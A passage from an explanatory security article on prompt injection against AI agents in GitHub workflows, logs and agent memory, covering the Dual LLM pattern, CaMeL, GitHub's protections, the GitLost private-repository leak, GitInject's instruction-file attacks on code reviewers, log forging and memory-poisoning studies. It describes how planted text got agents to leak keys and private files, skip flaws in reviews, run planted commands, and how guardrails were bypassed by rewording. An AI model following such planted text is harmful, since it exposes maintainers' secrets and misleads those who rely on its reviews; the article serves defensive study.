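The issue, the author and the clock have to stay the same, or the prompts may differ for reasons unrelated to the comment's text. The test should compare the prompts byte by byte, since two strings can look the same on the screen and contain different characters. It should compare them at the point where the program hands text to the model, and include the results of tools. Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow would have passed a test that looked only at the finished template. Comparing the model's answers would be a mistake, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

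Further cases can keep the command fixed and change the issue's title, the branch name, the file names and the author's display name. None of these changes should alter the prompt either. Another set should contain bodies that must produce no command, such as "/deploy staging" in a quotation, a code block or an HTML comment. Developers can also break the bot deliberately, by inserting the body into a prompt template, to check that the test fails.

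Testing with random text can cover only a tiny part of what people might write. But the example bot has only 14 possible prompts, ignoring the issue number, so the program can store them all and start the agent only if the prompt matches one of them. This check runs on every real comment, including those no tester thought of.

The permission check needs separate tests, because a comment from someone without permission can still produce the right prompt. One test should use an account with no access to the repository and a name ending in "[bot]". Anthropic's component would have failed that test until January 2026.

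## What can be done when the task requires reading the text?

Typed commands are no use for summarising or sorting bug reports, or for fixing the faults they describe, and many people want an agent for those jobs. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, lists issue triage and the analysis of failed tests among the uses of GitHub's system. Both tasks depend on text that strangers can write.

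A strict ban on untrusted text in prompts can't work when the task requires a model to read that text. The aim is then to give that model no means of doing serious harm, even if it follows instructions in the text.

Suppose the example project's bot is given three more jobs: choosing one of the 12 labels for each new issue, posting a one-paragraph summary, and proposing a fix. Choosing a label takes almost no power, posting a summary means speaking in the project's name, and proposing a fix requires a shell and a copy of the code. The available protection gets weaker from the first job to the third.

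### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but takes instructions only from trusted people. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and is treated as though an attacker could take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and passes values between them.

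Willison's example is an assistant that summarises an email. For an issue summary, the steps would be:

1. The maintainer asks for a summary of the newest issue, posted as a comment.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the issue and store it as VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the issue's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
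4. The controller tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to post VAR2.

The privileged model refers to VAR1 and VAR2 by name and never sees their contents. Even if a hidden passage in the issue took over the quarantined model completely, it could change only VAR2.

Willison allows the quarantined model's answer to go to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and ordinary code has checked that it does. The labelling job meets this condition. A wrong label is harmless as long as no other program acts on it, but if a second workflow closes every issue marked "duplicate", a wrong label can get a real bug report closed.

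The summary is riskier because people will read it. An attacker may be able to make it false or add a link that seems to come from the project. Willison also warns that links and images can leak data, since a web address can contain stolen text and a browser loads an image without anyone clicking. He would allow only addresses on an approved list. Giving the quarantined model only one public issue also helps, because it then has little to leak.

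Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake passes the untrusted text to the privileged model. A deceived model could also persuade a person to copy text to the privileged model by hand.

### When the plan is right and the data is wrong

The two-model design protects the choice and order of tool calls, but not the values passed to the tools. Willison illustrates this with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The privileged model can correctly plan to find the meeting notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, and then send the file. But somebody who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. Every step then runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

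CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor, describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model has read untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call without relying on a model's judgement. In Bob's case, a policy could block sending a private document to an address that came from the notes.

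An ordinary sandbox limits the programs and connections an agent can use, but it can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives an example in which a sandbox permits email, so a deceived agent can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

CaMeL's protection depends on its policies, which somebody has to make strict enough to block a wrong address without blocking legitimate work. The method is less suited to jobs like fixing a bug, where an agent usually decides which file to open next from what it has just read. The program can contain branches, but the privileged model has to have written them in advance. CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary is true, because a false sentence can have a correct record of its origin.

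Several features of Python also make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its information can flow, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out. *CaMeLoT* addresses this kind of checking with temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "no email goes out before somebody approves it".

The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, as quoted by Conffab, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. The researchers therefore ask which narrower agents can be both useful and resistant to prompt injection, and work through ten applications, from a simple operating-system assistant to a software engineering agent.

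The example bot could be kept narrow by starting a fresh model for every issue and discarding it afterwards. A planted instruction in one issue then can't affect the label on another, as it could in Google's batch-labelling workflow. However, this version of the bot can't find duplicates, because no model compares two issues.

### GitHub's version

GitHub Agentic Workflows is less strict because it is meant for agents that write code. Maintainers describe a job in plain English, and a compiler turns it into a workflow. GitHub made the system generally available on 28 October 2026. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the company assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

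The first protection is to clean the text. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a program that disables user mentions and phrases that would close an issue, replaces links to unapproved sites, strips control characters, normalises look-alike letters and cuts off very long input. It also turns the angle brackets of HTML tags into parentheses. These steps prevent accidental effects on the page, but they don't remove instructions. The angle brackets around the contributor's hidden passage become parentheses, and the passage still reaches the model. Removing HTML comments altogether, as Nakibly and Babo did in their test, would have removed the passage too.

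The second protection filters text by its author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the levels, each of which adds to the one above it:

| Setting | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| approved | Also anything by owners, members and collaborators |
| unapproved | Also anything by contributors and first-time contributors |
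| none | Also anything by anonymous users and newcomers with no history |

A project can block particular users at every level. Public repositories default to "approved", which would keep the example comment away from the agent. It would also hide nearly every bug report by an outsider, so GitHub Next suggests "unapproved" for triage. The filter therefore gives the most protection to agents that don't need strangers' text, such as one that refactors merged code.

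Maintainers can also let individual items through by adding a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. This is a sensible compromise for projects with a moderate number of issues, but a maintainer who reviews an item on the web page may unknowingly approve hidden text.

The third protection separates proposing an action from carrying it out. The agent's job has read-only permissions, so it can't post a comment directly and can only add a request to a list. After the agent has stopped, ordinary code checks whether the maintainer allowed that kind of action and whether the number of requests exceeds a limit, such as three pull requests. It also removes unwanted links and secrets from the content. A second model checks for leaked credentials and malicious code, and can stop the run. Separate jobs, each with only the permission it needs, then carry out the remaining requests.

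The second model reads output that an attacker may have shaped, so the attacker might deceive it too. But the second model can't write to the repository, so deceiving it only removes one of the checks.

Unlike Willison's quarantined model, this agent both reads untrusted text and chooses its own tools. That makes it more useful for fixing bugs, but its security depends more on the maintainer's settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover custom jobs that a maintainer adds or workflows that give the agent direct write permissions.

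### Taking the secrets out of reach

GitHub keeps keys out of the agent's reach so that the agent can't reveal them. It runs the agent in a container, a walled-off environment on the runner, and keeps the keys in other containers. The agent sends its language-model requests to a proxy, which adds the key and passes them on. A manipulated agent can still use the proxy and run up a bill, but it can't post the key in a comment.

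In June 2026, Microsoft described what can happen when a vendor removes secrets from only some of an agent's tools. Anthropic's Claude Code component ran its shell tool in a sandbox without the credentials, but its file-reading tool ran in the main process, which still held the key for Anthropic's service. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so the file-reading tool could read the key from there. In Microsoft's lab, planted text presented reading that file as a compliance review and got the model to alter the key before printing it. The alteration got past both the model's tendency to refuse to print credentials and GitHub's scanner, which looks for known key formats.

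Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May that stops the reading tool from opening several sensitive system files. This closes the path Microsoft found, but keeping the key out of the process would be safer, because a list of forbidden files protects the key only if the list is complete.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of these three things in the same workflow: process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The rule is easy to apply to a workflow file, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Microsoft also found an attack on a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read files and open pull requests. A stranger's feature request led the bot to propose a page containing invisible malicious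 code. If someone had merged it, the code would have run in readers' browsers and stolen their login sessions. The attack required only that the bot accept strangers' text and be able to propose changes, so it didn't need a secret from the runner.

### GitLost

Data can be sensitive without being a credential. In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that leaked the contents of a private repository. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow described in Levi's *GitLost* read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

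The attack required only the ability to open an issue. The researchers opened one that looked like an ordinary business request, and an automated process assigned it, which started the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers kept rewording the request until one small change got past them.

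Most of GitHub's protections didn't address this kind of harm. The agent needed no write access to the repository, because the harm came from what it read. Posting a comment was its job, so a check on permitted actions would not have stopped it. A scan for credentials would not flag an ordinary private document either. Levi doesn't say whether the author filter was on.

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi blames a mismatch between the agent's organisation-wide permissions and its input, which could come from anyone. Without read access to the private repository, the agent could not have posted its contents, even when deceived. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma advises, among other things, giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they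 can disclose in public.

GitHub responded slowly. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported in July that the company had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation and had not answered The Register's questions. Forkast says GitHub later described the vulnerable configuration there but issued no security advisory. The two reports are consistent if GitHub made that change after the first report.

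The problem is partly a configuration mistake, because somebody chose to give the agent that access. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with persuasive wording. But the system also lacks a control that would have helped. GitHub Next acknowledges that it labels data from private repositories but doesn't yet block its release, and that the author filter can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. CaMeL's record of who may read each value is meant for this situation. Until GitHub has something similar, the safe setting is to limit an agent that reads public issues to the one repository it works on.

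### Text that arrives with the code

A stranger's text can reach the model without passing through the prompt template. Tools can fetch it, as in RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow, or it can arrive as a file when the workflow copies the project's code onto the runner.

A coding agent's software loads instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md before the work starts and gives them the operator's authority. Maintainers use these files to explain how to run the tests or which style to follow. A workflow that reviews a pull request usually copies the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file an outside contributor has added or changed. The model then receives the contributor's text as if the maintainer had written it.

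Isbarov and colleagues tested this in live workflows. Their framework, GitInject, creates a fresh repository, installs a workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. After the run, it checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers used the vendors' published workflows unchanged, except that they gave Google's a trigger that makes secrets available to pull requests from outsiders. Google documents this option with a warning.

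Live runs matter because simulations often give the wrong answer. The researchers compared GitInject with three simulated test suites on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked in live runs. The best suite, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly flagged eight routes that real sandboxes or network rules blocked. The other two suites missed all 14, but both still matched the live results on 80% of the routes because most routes don't work.

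GitInject covers 11 attacks. Six use an instruction file, three to steal credentials and three to make a reviewer overlook a flaw. Three use the text of a pull request to steal a token, mislead the reviewer or run up the model bill. The last two use the text of an issue to steal a token or list the owner's private repositories. The researchers tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 succeeded. All four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline) were vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

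An attacker may need little power to sway a reviewer's judgement. In one attack, a pull request added a security check whose timing could reveal the secret values it compared, along with an instruction file telling the reviewer that another team handled such comparisons. Claude did not report the flaw in its review, but did in a run without the instruction file.

The next table compares the two routes, leaving out the attack on the bill:

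| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

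Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed both attacks in an instruction file. The wording doesn't explain the difference, because on all three Gemini models the same request for Google's model key failed every time in a pull request's text and succeeded every time in GEMINI.md. The researchers also had a model write ten new versions of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked from the instruction file, and none worked from the pull request's text.

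Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so a better model can help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both instruction files. The researchers can't tell whether capability, training or the vendors' own instructions made the difference. The vendors of all nine models have since released newer ones, and two attacks per model give little basis for predicting how those behave.

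Beyond GitHub, two of the attacks on Claude Code worked from an instruction file on GitLab and Hugging Face, in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked from the pull request's text. The researchers suspect this is because the agent there doesn't separate the two kinds of text.

Untrusted text can also reach the model through test logs. The researchers used a workflow in which Claude reads the output of failing tests and repairs them, and wrote a test whose failure message contained instructions. When they ran it from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. The workflow never started from an outsider's account, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks for. The attack therefore needed someone who could already push code to the project, and the researchers did not count it among their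 11.

### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then measured several defences on the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each set-up five ordinary review tasks, to see how much useful work it could still do:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that still work | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Don't store the GitHub token with the copied code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four on the reviewer's judgement, theft of Google's model key, the bill |
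| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four on judgement, the bill |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Two through pull request text, the bill |
| Restrict tools, delete Markdown and don't store the token | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One on judgement, the bill |
| Accept pull requests only from trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can't merge |
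| Trusted authors, restricted tools, no Markdown and no stored token | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

GitHub's standard step for copying code leaves the workflow's token in a settings file, where an agent that can read files may find it. Setting the step's `persist-credentials` option to `false` keeps the token out of that file. This one-line change is worth making in every project, though it doesn't protect other keys on the runner.

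Deleting Markdown files blocks the instruction files in the test, but it also removes the documentation. It may not block new kinds of instruction files, because vendors decide which files their agents treat as instructions and keep adding more. Gemini's software can load commands from files in another format, and Claude's component supports custom tools written in ordinary programming languages. The researchers didn't test either of these.

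A project could avoid much of this by copying only its main branch and giving the agent the proposed changes as text. The agent would still read a stranger's words, but without the operator's authority, and most of the models in the test resisted that form of attack. The agent could no longer run the proposed code, but a reviewer doesn't always need to.

The trusted-author filter got a perfect score partly because all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list, whom it refuses to serve. It has no effect on a malicious instruction file that somebody has already merged. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run stops every attack the maintainer rejects, but once the maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as before.

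Most defences don't stop an attacker from running up the project's model bill, because the attacker only asks the agent to do a lot of work. The attacker fills a pull request with as much text as GitHub allows, and the component sends that text to the model again at every step. The researchers estimate that this costs the project $1.11 per pull request if the agent complies and $0.32 if it refuses. Enforcing a length limit in ordinary code before the model starts would reduce the cost, but it would also reject some long, legitimate pull requests.

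These figures are rough. The researchers ran each attack five times per set-up, and on GitHub every attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. With so few runs, five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and five successes with one as low as 57%. Completing five tasks rather than four is also a difference of only one task. The researchers caution that blocking the commands they tried doesn't show that every other way to reach a credential is blocked.

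Attacks on judgement are the hardest to prevent by limiting the agent's power. An AI reviewer can leave a flaw out of its report without using a shell, a secret or write access, and the comment it posts is still the kind it was supposed to post. Taking away its ability to merge helps only if the person who does merge isn't relying on the review. A project can safely use an AI reviewer to find faults, because a maintainer can check each one, but it shouldn't treat a review that finds nothing as a reason to approve a stranger's code.

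## Why is it dangerous to store a raw comment in a log or database?

A raw comment in a log can reveal a secret, look like an entry the bot wrote, trigger a feature of the logging software, or end up in another model's prompt months later. Databases, support tickets and agents' saved notes carry much the same risks and often keep text for longer.

### Who can read the access key

The contributor in the example should cancel the access key they pasted, since deleting the comment leaves the logged copies in place. But people often don't notice such a mistake, and companies commonly send copies of their logs to a search service, to backups and to outside support staff, each with its own readers and deletion dates. These copies may also hold personal data, such as a customer's email address in an error message. A project that promises to erase someone's data has to find it in all of these places.

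If the bot runs as a workflow in a public repository, anyone signed in to GitHub can read what each step printed to the log. GitHub keeps the logs for 90 days by default. A step can also write a run summary, a Markdown report shown on the run's page. If the summary repeats the comment, GitHub renders the Markdown again, so a maintainer who reads the summary still can't see the hidden passage.

GitHub replaces a project's registered secrets with asterisks in workflow logs. But the key in the comment belongs to the contributor, so nobody has registered it with the project. GitHub will mask it only if it is in one of the common formats that GitHub recognises.

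In March 2025, attackers used workflow logs to expose secrets from many projects at once by altering tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable component that lists the files a pull request changes. The component's versions are marked with tags, labels that each point to one exact copy of the code. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Puts Thousands of Projects at Risk* (Gooding, 2025) reports that someone gained access to the component's repository, probably with a stolen credential, and pointed tags v1 through v45.0.7 at an altered copy. Projects that had asked for an old, trusted version got the altered one the next time their workflows ran.

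According to a copy of GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms, the altered code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the log. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets, and warns that they may be doubly encoded in the log. A mask that matches only the original text won't hide an encoded secret, and anyone who knows the encoding can reverse it.

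More than 23,000 repositories used the component, but a project published its secrets only if a workflow ran during the attack and outsiders could read the log. According to social media posts that Intruder collected, 218 repositories were compromised, or about 1% of those using the component. CISA told affected projects to replace every exposed secret immediately. Deleting the logs would not have been enough, because nobody could tell who had already read them. A bot that prints raw comments in a public workflow publishes the contributor's key in the same kind of log, although this attack didn't involve a comment.

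An attacker can also use logging to steal data from an agent. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The attacker publishes a logging tool and a second tool whose description includes an instruction to use the logging tool. If the attack succeeds, the agent sends the logging tool the user's query and the reply it is about to give, then finishes the user's task as usual.

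### How a line break forges an entry

Many logs are text files with one entry per line, so a line break in a comment can begin what looks like a new entry. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public list of software weaknesses, numbers this one CWE-117. Suppose the bot logs each comment it receives, and the log contains these two lines:

```
10:02:11 INFO comment from visitor-7: /retest
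10:02:12 INFO staging deployment approved by maintainer-2
```

The bot wrote only one entry here. The visitor typed the line break and the whole second line, including the time. Someone who later investigates a faulty deployment may blame the wrong person, and a program that counts approvals may count one that never happened. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, note that attackers use log injection to hide their actions and hinder investigators. Misleading entries can also appear by accident. The terminal output in the example comment might include several lines that begin with "ERROR", and each could set off an alarm about a fault on the contributor's own computer.

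Structured logging prevents the forgery by storing each entry as a record with named fields, usually in a format called JSON:

```
{"time": "10:02:11", "event": "comment", "author": "visitor-7",
 "text": "/retest\n10:02:12 INFO staging deployment approved by maintainer-2"}
```

The line break after the author field is there only to fit the example on the page. The visitor's own line break has become `\n`, two ordinary characters inside a quoted value, so a program that reads the log finds one comment and no approval. Escaping protects a database query in the same way. The bot has to use a JSON library to write the record, because if the programmer joins strings by hand, a quotation mark in the comment can end the value early and let the visitor add fields.

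The protection also ends when a person or a model reads the record. Some log viewers turn `\n` back into a line break for convenience, so the false approval may again appear on its own line. A model that reads the raw record still receives the false approval and relies only on its training to recognize it as part of a comment.

### When the logger acts on the text

A logger should copy text without interpreting it. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, instead searched each message for expressions in a special notation and replaced them with values, such as the machine's name. One kind of expression made the library fetch an object from a network address given in the expression. Log4Shell, as this flaw is known, became public in December 2021. Anyone who could get such an expression into a log could make many servers download and run their code. The flaw received the maximum severity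 score of 10. Minecraft's server logged chat, so players could exploit the flaw by typing a chat message.

Log4Shell affected even programs that passed a comment to Log4j separately from the fixed part of the message, much as a parameterised query does, because the library joined the two before it looked for expressions. The developers turned off expression processing in log messages by default, then removed it. A program that logged only a comment's number, never its text, would not have exposed the flaw through comments.

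GitHub workflows had a similar problem. GitHub's runner reads what each step prints and runs lines in a certain format as commands. Until November 2020, one of these commands set an environment variable for all later steps, and another added a folder to the system's search path for programs. If a step printed an issue's title or a comment for debugging, the stranger who wrote that text could therefore change how the rest of the job ran. By setting a suitable variable, they could get a later program to run their code. Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero, a security research team, reported the flaw (CVE-2020-15228).

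GitHub disabled both commands. A step that needs to set a variable now writes it to a special file, so printing a comment no longer has this effect. But a line break in that file can start a new setting, so a step that copies a comment into it without precautions reintroduces the flaw. The runner still acts on some other printed commands, including one that attaches an error message to the run and one that masks a chosen word in the rest of the log. These are much less dangerous, though a stranger can make an incident harder to investigate by masking words in the log.

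### Models that diagnose faults from logs

Many companies now use models to read logs, find the cause of a fault and sometimes repair it. If the example bot logs a raw comment, the hidden passage may reach one of these models even if it never reaches the bot's own. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends that designers assume this from the start, because outsiders choose many of the strings that a cloud service records, such as the names of stored files and the text that a browser uses to identify itself.

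Pasquini and colleagues built an attack on such operations agents that needs no access to the logs. The attacker sends the target's public website a request that causes an error and contains a false explanation of a fault and a suggested repair. The application logs part of the request. The attacker then requests many pages that don't exist, which raises an alarm and starts the agent. The agent searches the logs, finds the explanation and may conclude that it should install an older version of the database software with a flaw the attacker knows how to exploit.

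The planted text offers what looks like a solution, so it doesn't have to order the agent to abandon its task. In tests, it got past detectors from Microsoft and Meta. The researchers' own defence removes the parts of each log entry that users can write, and they report that it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at diagnosing real faults. This suggests that an agent seldom needs users' exact words to find out why a server failed.

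*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models obey a command in a log. Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless entries, placed them among realistic material in Amazon's cloud services, and asked eight models to investigate. The test software intercepted any commands the models requested. Each model saw each item five times.

| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried it when told only to report | Tried a dangerous command after a harmless entry |
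|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the models to report problems and not repair them made a large difference to every model that had followed the attacks. Removing the tools for making changes would be safer still, since Llama ignored the instruction nearly a third of the time. The last column shows that logs can mislead an agent even without an attacker. Some of the harmless entries described resolved incidents and included the commands used to fix them, and a model that treats such a record as instructions may repeat the repair.

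Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried the exact planted command, but it tried some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. So the planted text seems to have influenced it, although Shah's software identified dangerous commands with simple, unvalidated text patterns. Most of these models are now out of date, so the rates probably overstate the risk with the best current ones.

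Microsoft's input filter flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, but both detected the same planted text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, error codes and references to official-looking procedures apparently make an attack look like text that these filters have learned to ignore.

A model that can't run anything may still cause the people who rely on it to miss an attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst. For each test they generated 200 log entries and added text addressed to the model to the 120 that recorded attacks such as SQL injection. With no defence, false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of the attacks as harmless, and text that imitated the end of the log misled it in 96% of summaries. The second figure was still 38% when the researchers limited the summaries to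 prepared templates.

Most of the misleading summaries left out the attack or played it down without describing it as harmless, so a check for a wrong label would have missed nearly all of them. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and these percentages don't transfer to newer ones. The difference between the tasks is more useful, because a summary can be wrong in many more ways than a label.

### Text that an agent saves for itself

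If an agent keeps files and memories between sessions, an attacker's text saved there does nothing until a later session loads it. By then, the attacker and the original comment may both be gone. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which a site saves one visitor's text and another visitor's browser later runs it as code.

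A workflow with several agent runs can have this flaw even without a memory feature. In August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). One targeted the workflow that OpenAI used to find duplicate issues in its Codex repository. Instructions could persist from one agent run to the next, so an attacker could manipulate the second agent through a malicious file (SC Media, *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*). Starting a fresh model for each run doesn't help if the new model reads files that the old one left behind. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it had attacked.

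Xie and colleagues tested 486 such cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance systems. They gave an agent the attacker's text in one session, ended the session, and started a new one with an innocent request. Only the stored files and data carried over. Across five models, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. Stored text always reached the later prompt if the software loaded it automatically, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. Planting false facts succeeded much more often (73.6%) than trying to change the agent's preferences (6.8%).

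Where software loads a memory may also matter. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an agent, Hermes, that copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. If a stranger's sentence gets into that memory, it then appears in the part of the prompt meant for the operator's instructions.

An attacker can also plant a false memory through a document. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid text in news articles, code and other material to make an assistant remember something untrue about its user. When the false memory was meant to affect the assistant's later actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. A separate program that chose memories for later sessions picked the false one at least 94% of the time for related tasks and at most 18% for unrelated ones, so a project that later tests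 its agent on an unrelated task could easily miss the attack. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

*MemoryDojo*, by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed comparison of memory systems. They planted text in one tool result in the first session of a series, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and each series in the table stayed within one kind of work, such as banking. The last column shows the results after another model rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

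| Memory system | Planted text saved | Later tasks where it came back | Later tasks it affected | Later tasks affected, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti saved the planted text nearly every time, but it gives the agent short extracted facts instead of the original record, and those facts often left the planted text out. Mem0 extracts facts before saving anything, which probably explains why it saved the text less often. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found a similar pattern, with memories that kept whole passages the most vulnerable and those that broke the text into separate facts comparatively robust. In both studies, though, a model that could be misled did some of the extracting, so extraction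 protects less reliably than a fixed set of typed fields.

Planted text is difficult to clean up because an agent that acts on it may save a note about what it did, and this note can also influence later sessions. Yang and colleagues found such notes in all five systems. Deleting the original entry would leave the notes in place, and they may make the false instruction look like established practice.

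A long history of innocent conversations weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. After about 50 earlier conversations, and with varied kinds of work, the planted text affected no later tasks in Letta and about 5% in Memora, where it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs. The user may not notice, because the agent usually finishes the job. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent writes the expense summary its user requested but names the wrong company as the recipient, because of a note it imported in an earlier session.

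Filters that look for prompt injection don't solve this either. Of the four that Xie and colleagues tested, the best detected 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 36.2% when it came back.

### Tracing tools record whole prompts

Developers use tracing tools to follow an agent's run step by step and find where it went wrong. For ordinary software, a trace can consist mostly of names, times and error codes. OpenObserve, which sells such tools, points out that a developer can usually fix a slow database query without seeing the data, but has to read the prompt and answer to understand a bad response from a model. Developers are therefore strongly tempted to record everything.

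A tool that records every full prompt makes many more copies of a comment than an ordinary log does. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If it reads a comment at the start of a run and then takes 20 steps, the tool may store the comment 20 times, in addition to the tool result that first contained it. The trace also collects text from places the bot's designer never thought to check for secrets, such as files the agent opened and the output of its commands. If another agent later reads the traces to find out why a run failed, all of that text enters its prompt.

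OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for logs and traces, has rules for recording the use of models. An earlier version, available on CNCFStack, specified that tools should not capture user input or model output by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows tools to record what a user sends to a model but doesn't require it. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes the current rule as opt-in, so developers have to switch recording on, and adds that support varies between programming languages.

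A maintainer can't assume from this that a given tool leaves prompts out. The rules are still in development and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now have their own repository. Tools built for version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep their existing format unless the developer chooses otherwise, so two libraries in one program may follow different versions. Other tracing products have their own formats and defaults.

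The default also protects a project only until somebody changes it, perhaps to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on logging full prompts. A developer is most likely to turn on full recording after an agent has behaved strangely, which is when the prompts are most likely to contain an attack. If the setting stays on, the tool will also record any access key a contributor later pastes by mistake.

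## How is text redacted before it is stored, and how well does redaction work?

A bot can keep a pasted key out of its logs by recording only a fixed set of permitted fields, or by recording the whole comment after removing whatever looks sensitive. The first method requires no judgement about the text, but the second depends on a detector to find the sensitive data. In tests from 2025 and 2026, detectors missed between none and nearly all of it.

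### A record without the comment

With permitted fields, the example bot would write this when the contributor's comment arrives:

```
{"time": "2026-12-04T10:02:11Z",
 "comment_id": 2947105538,
 "author_id": 20718455,
 "command": "RETEST",
 "outcome": "accepted",
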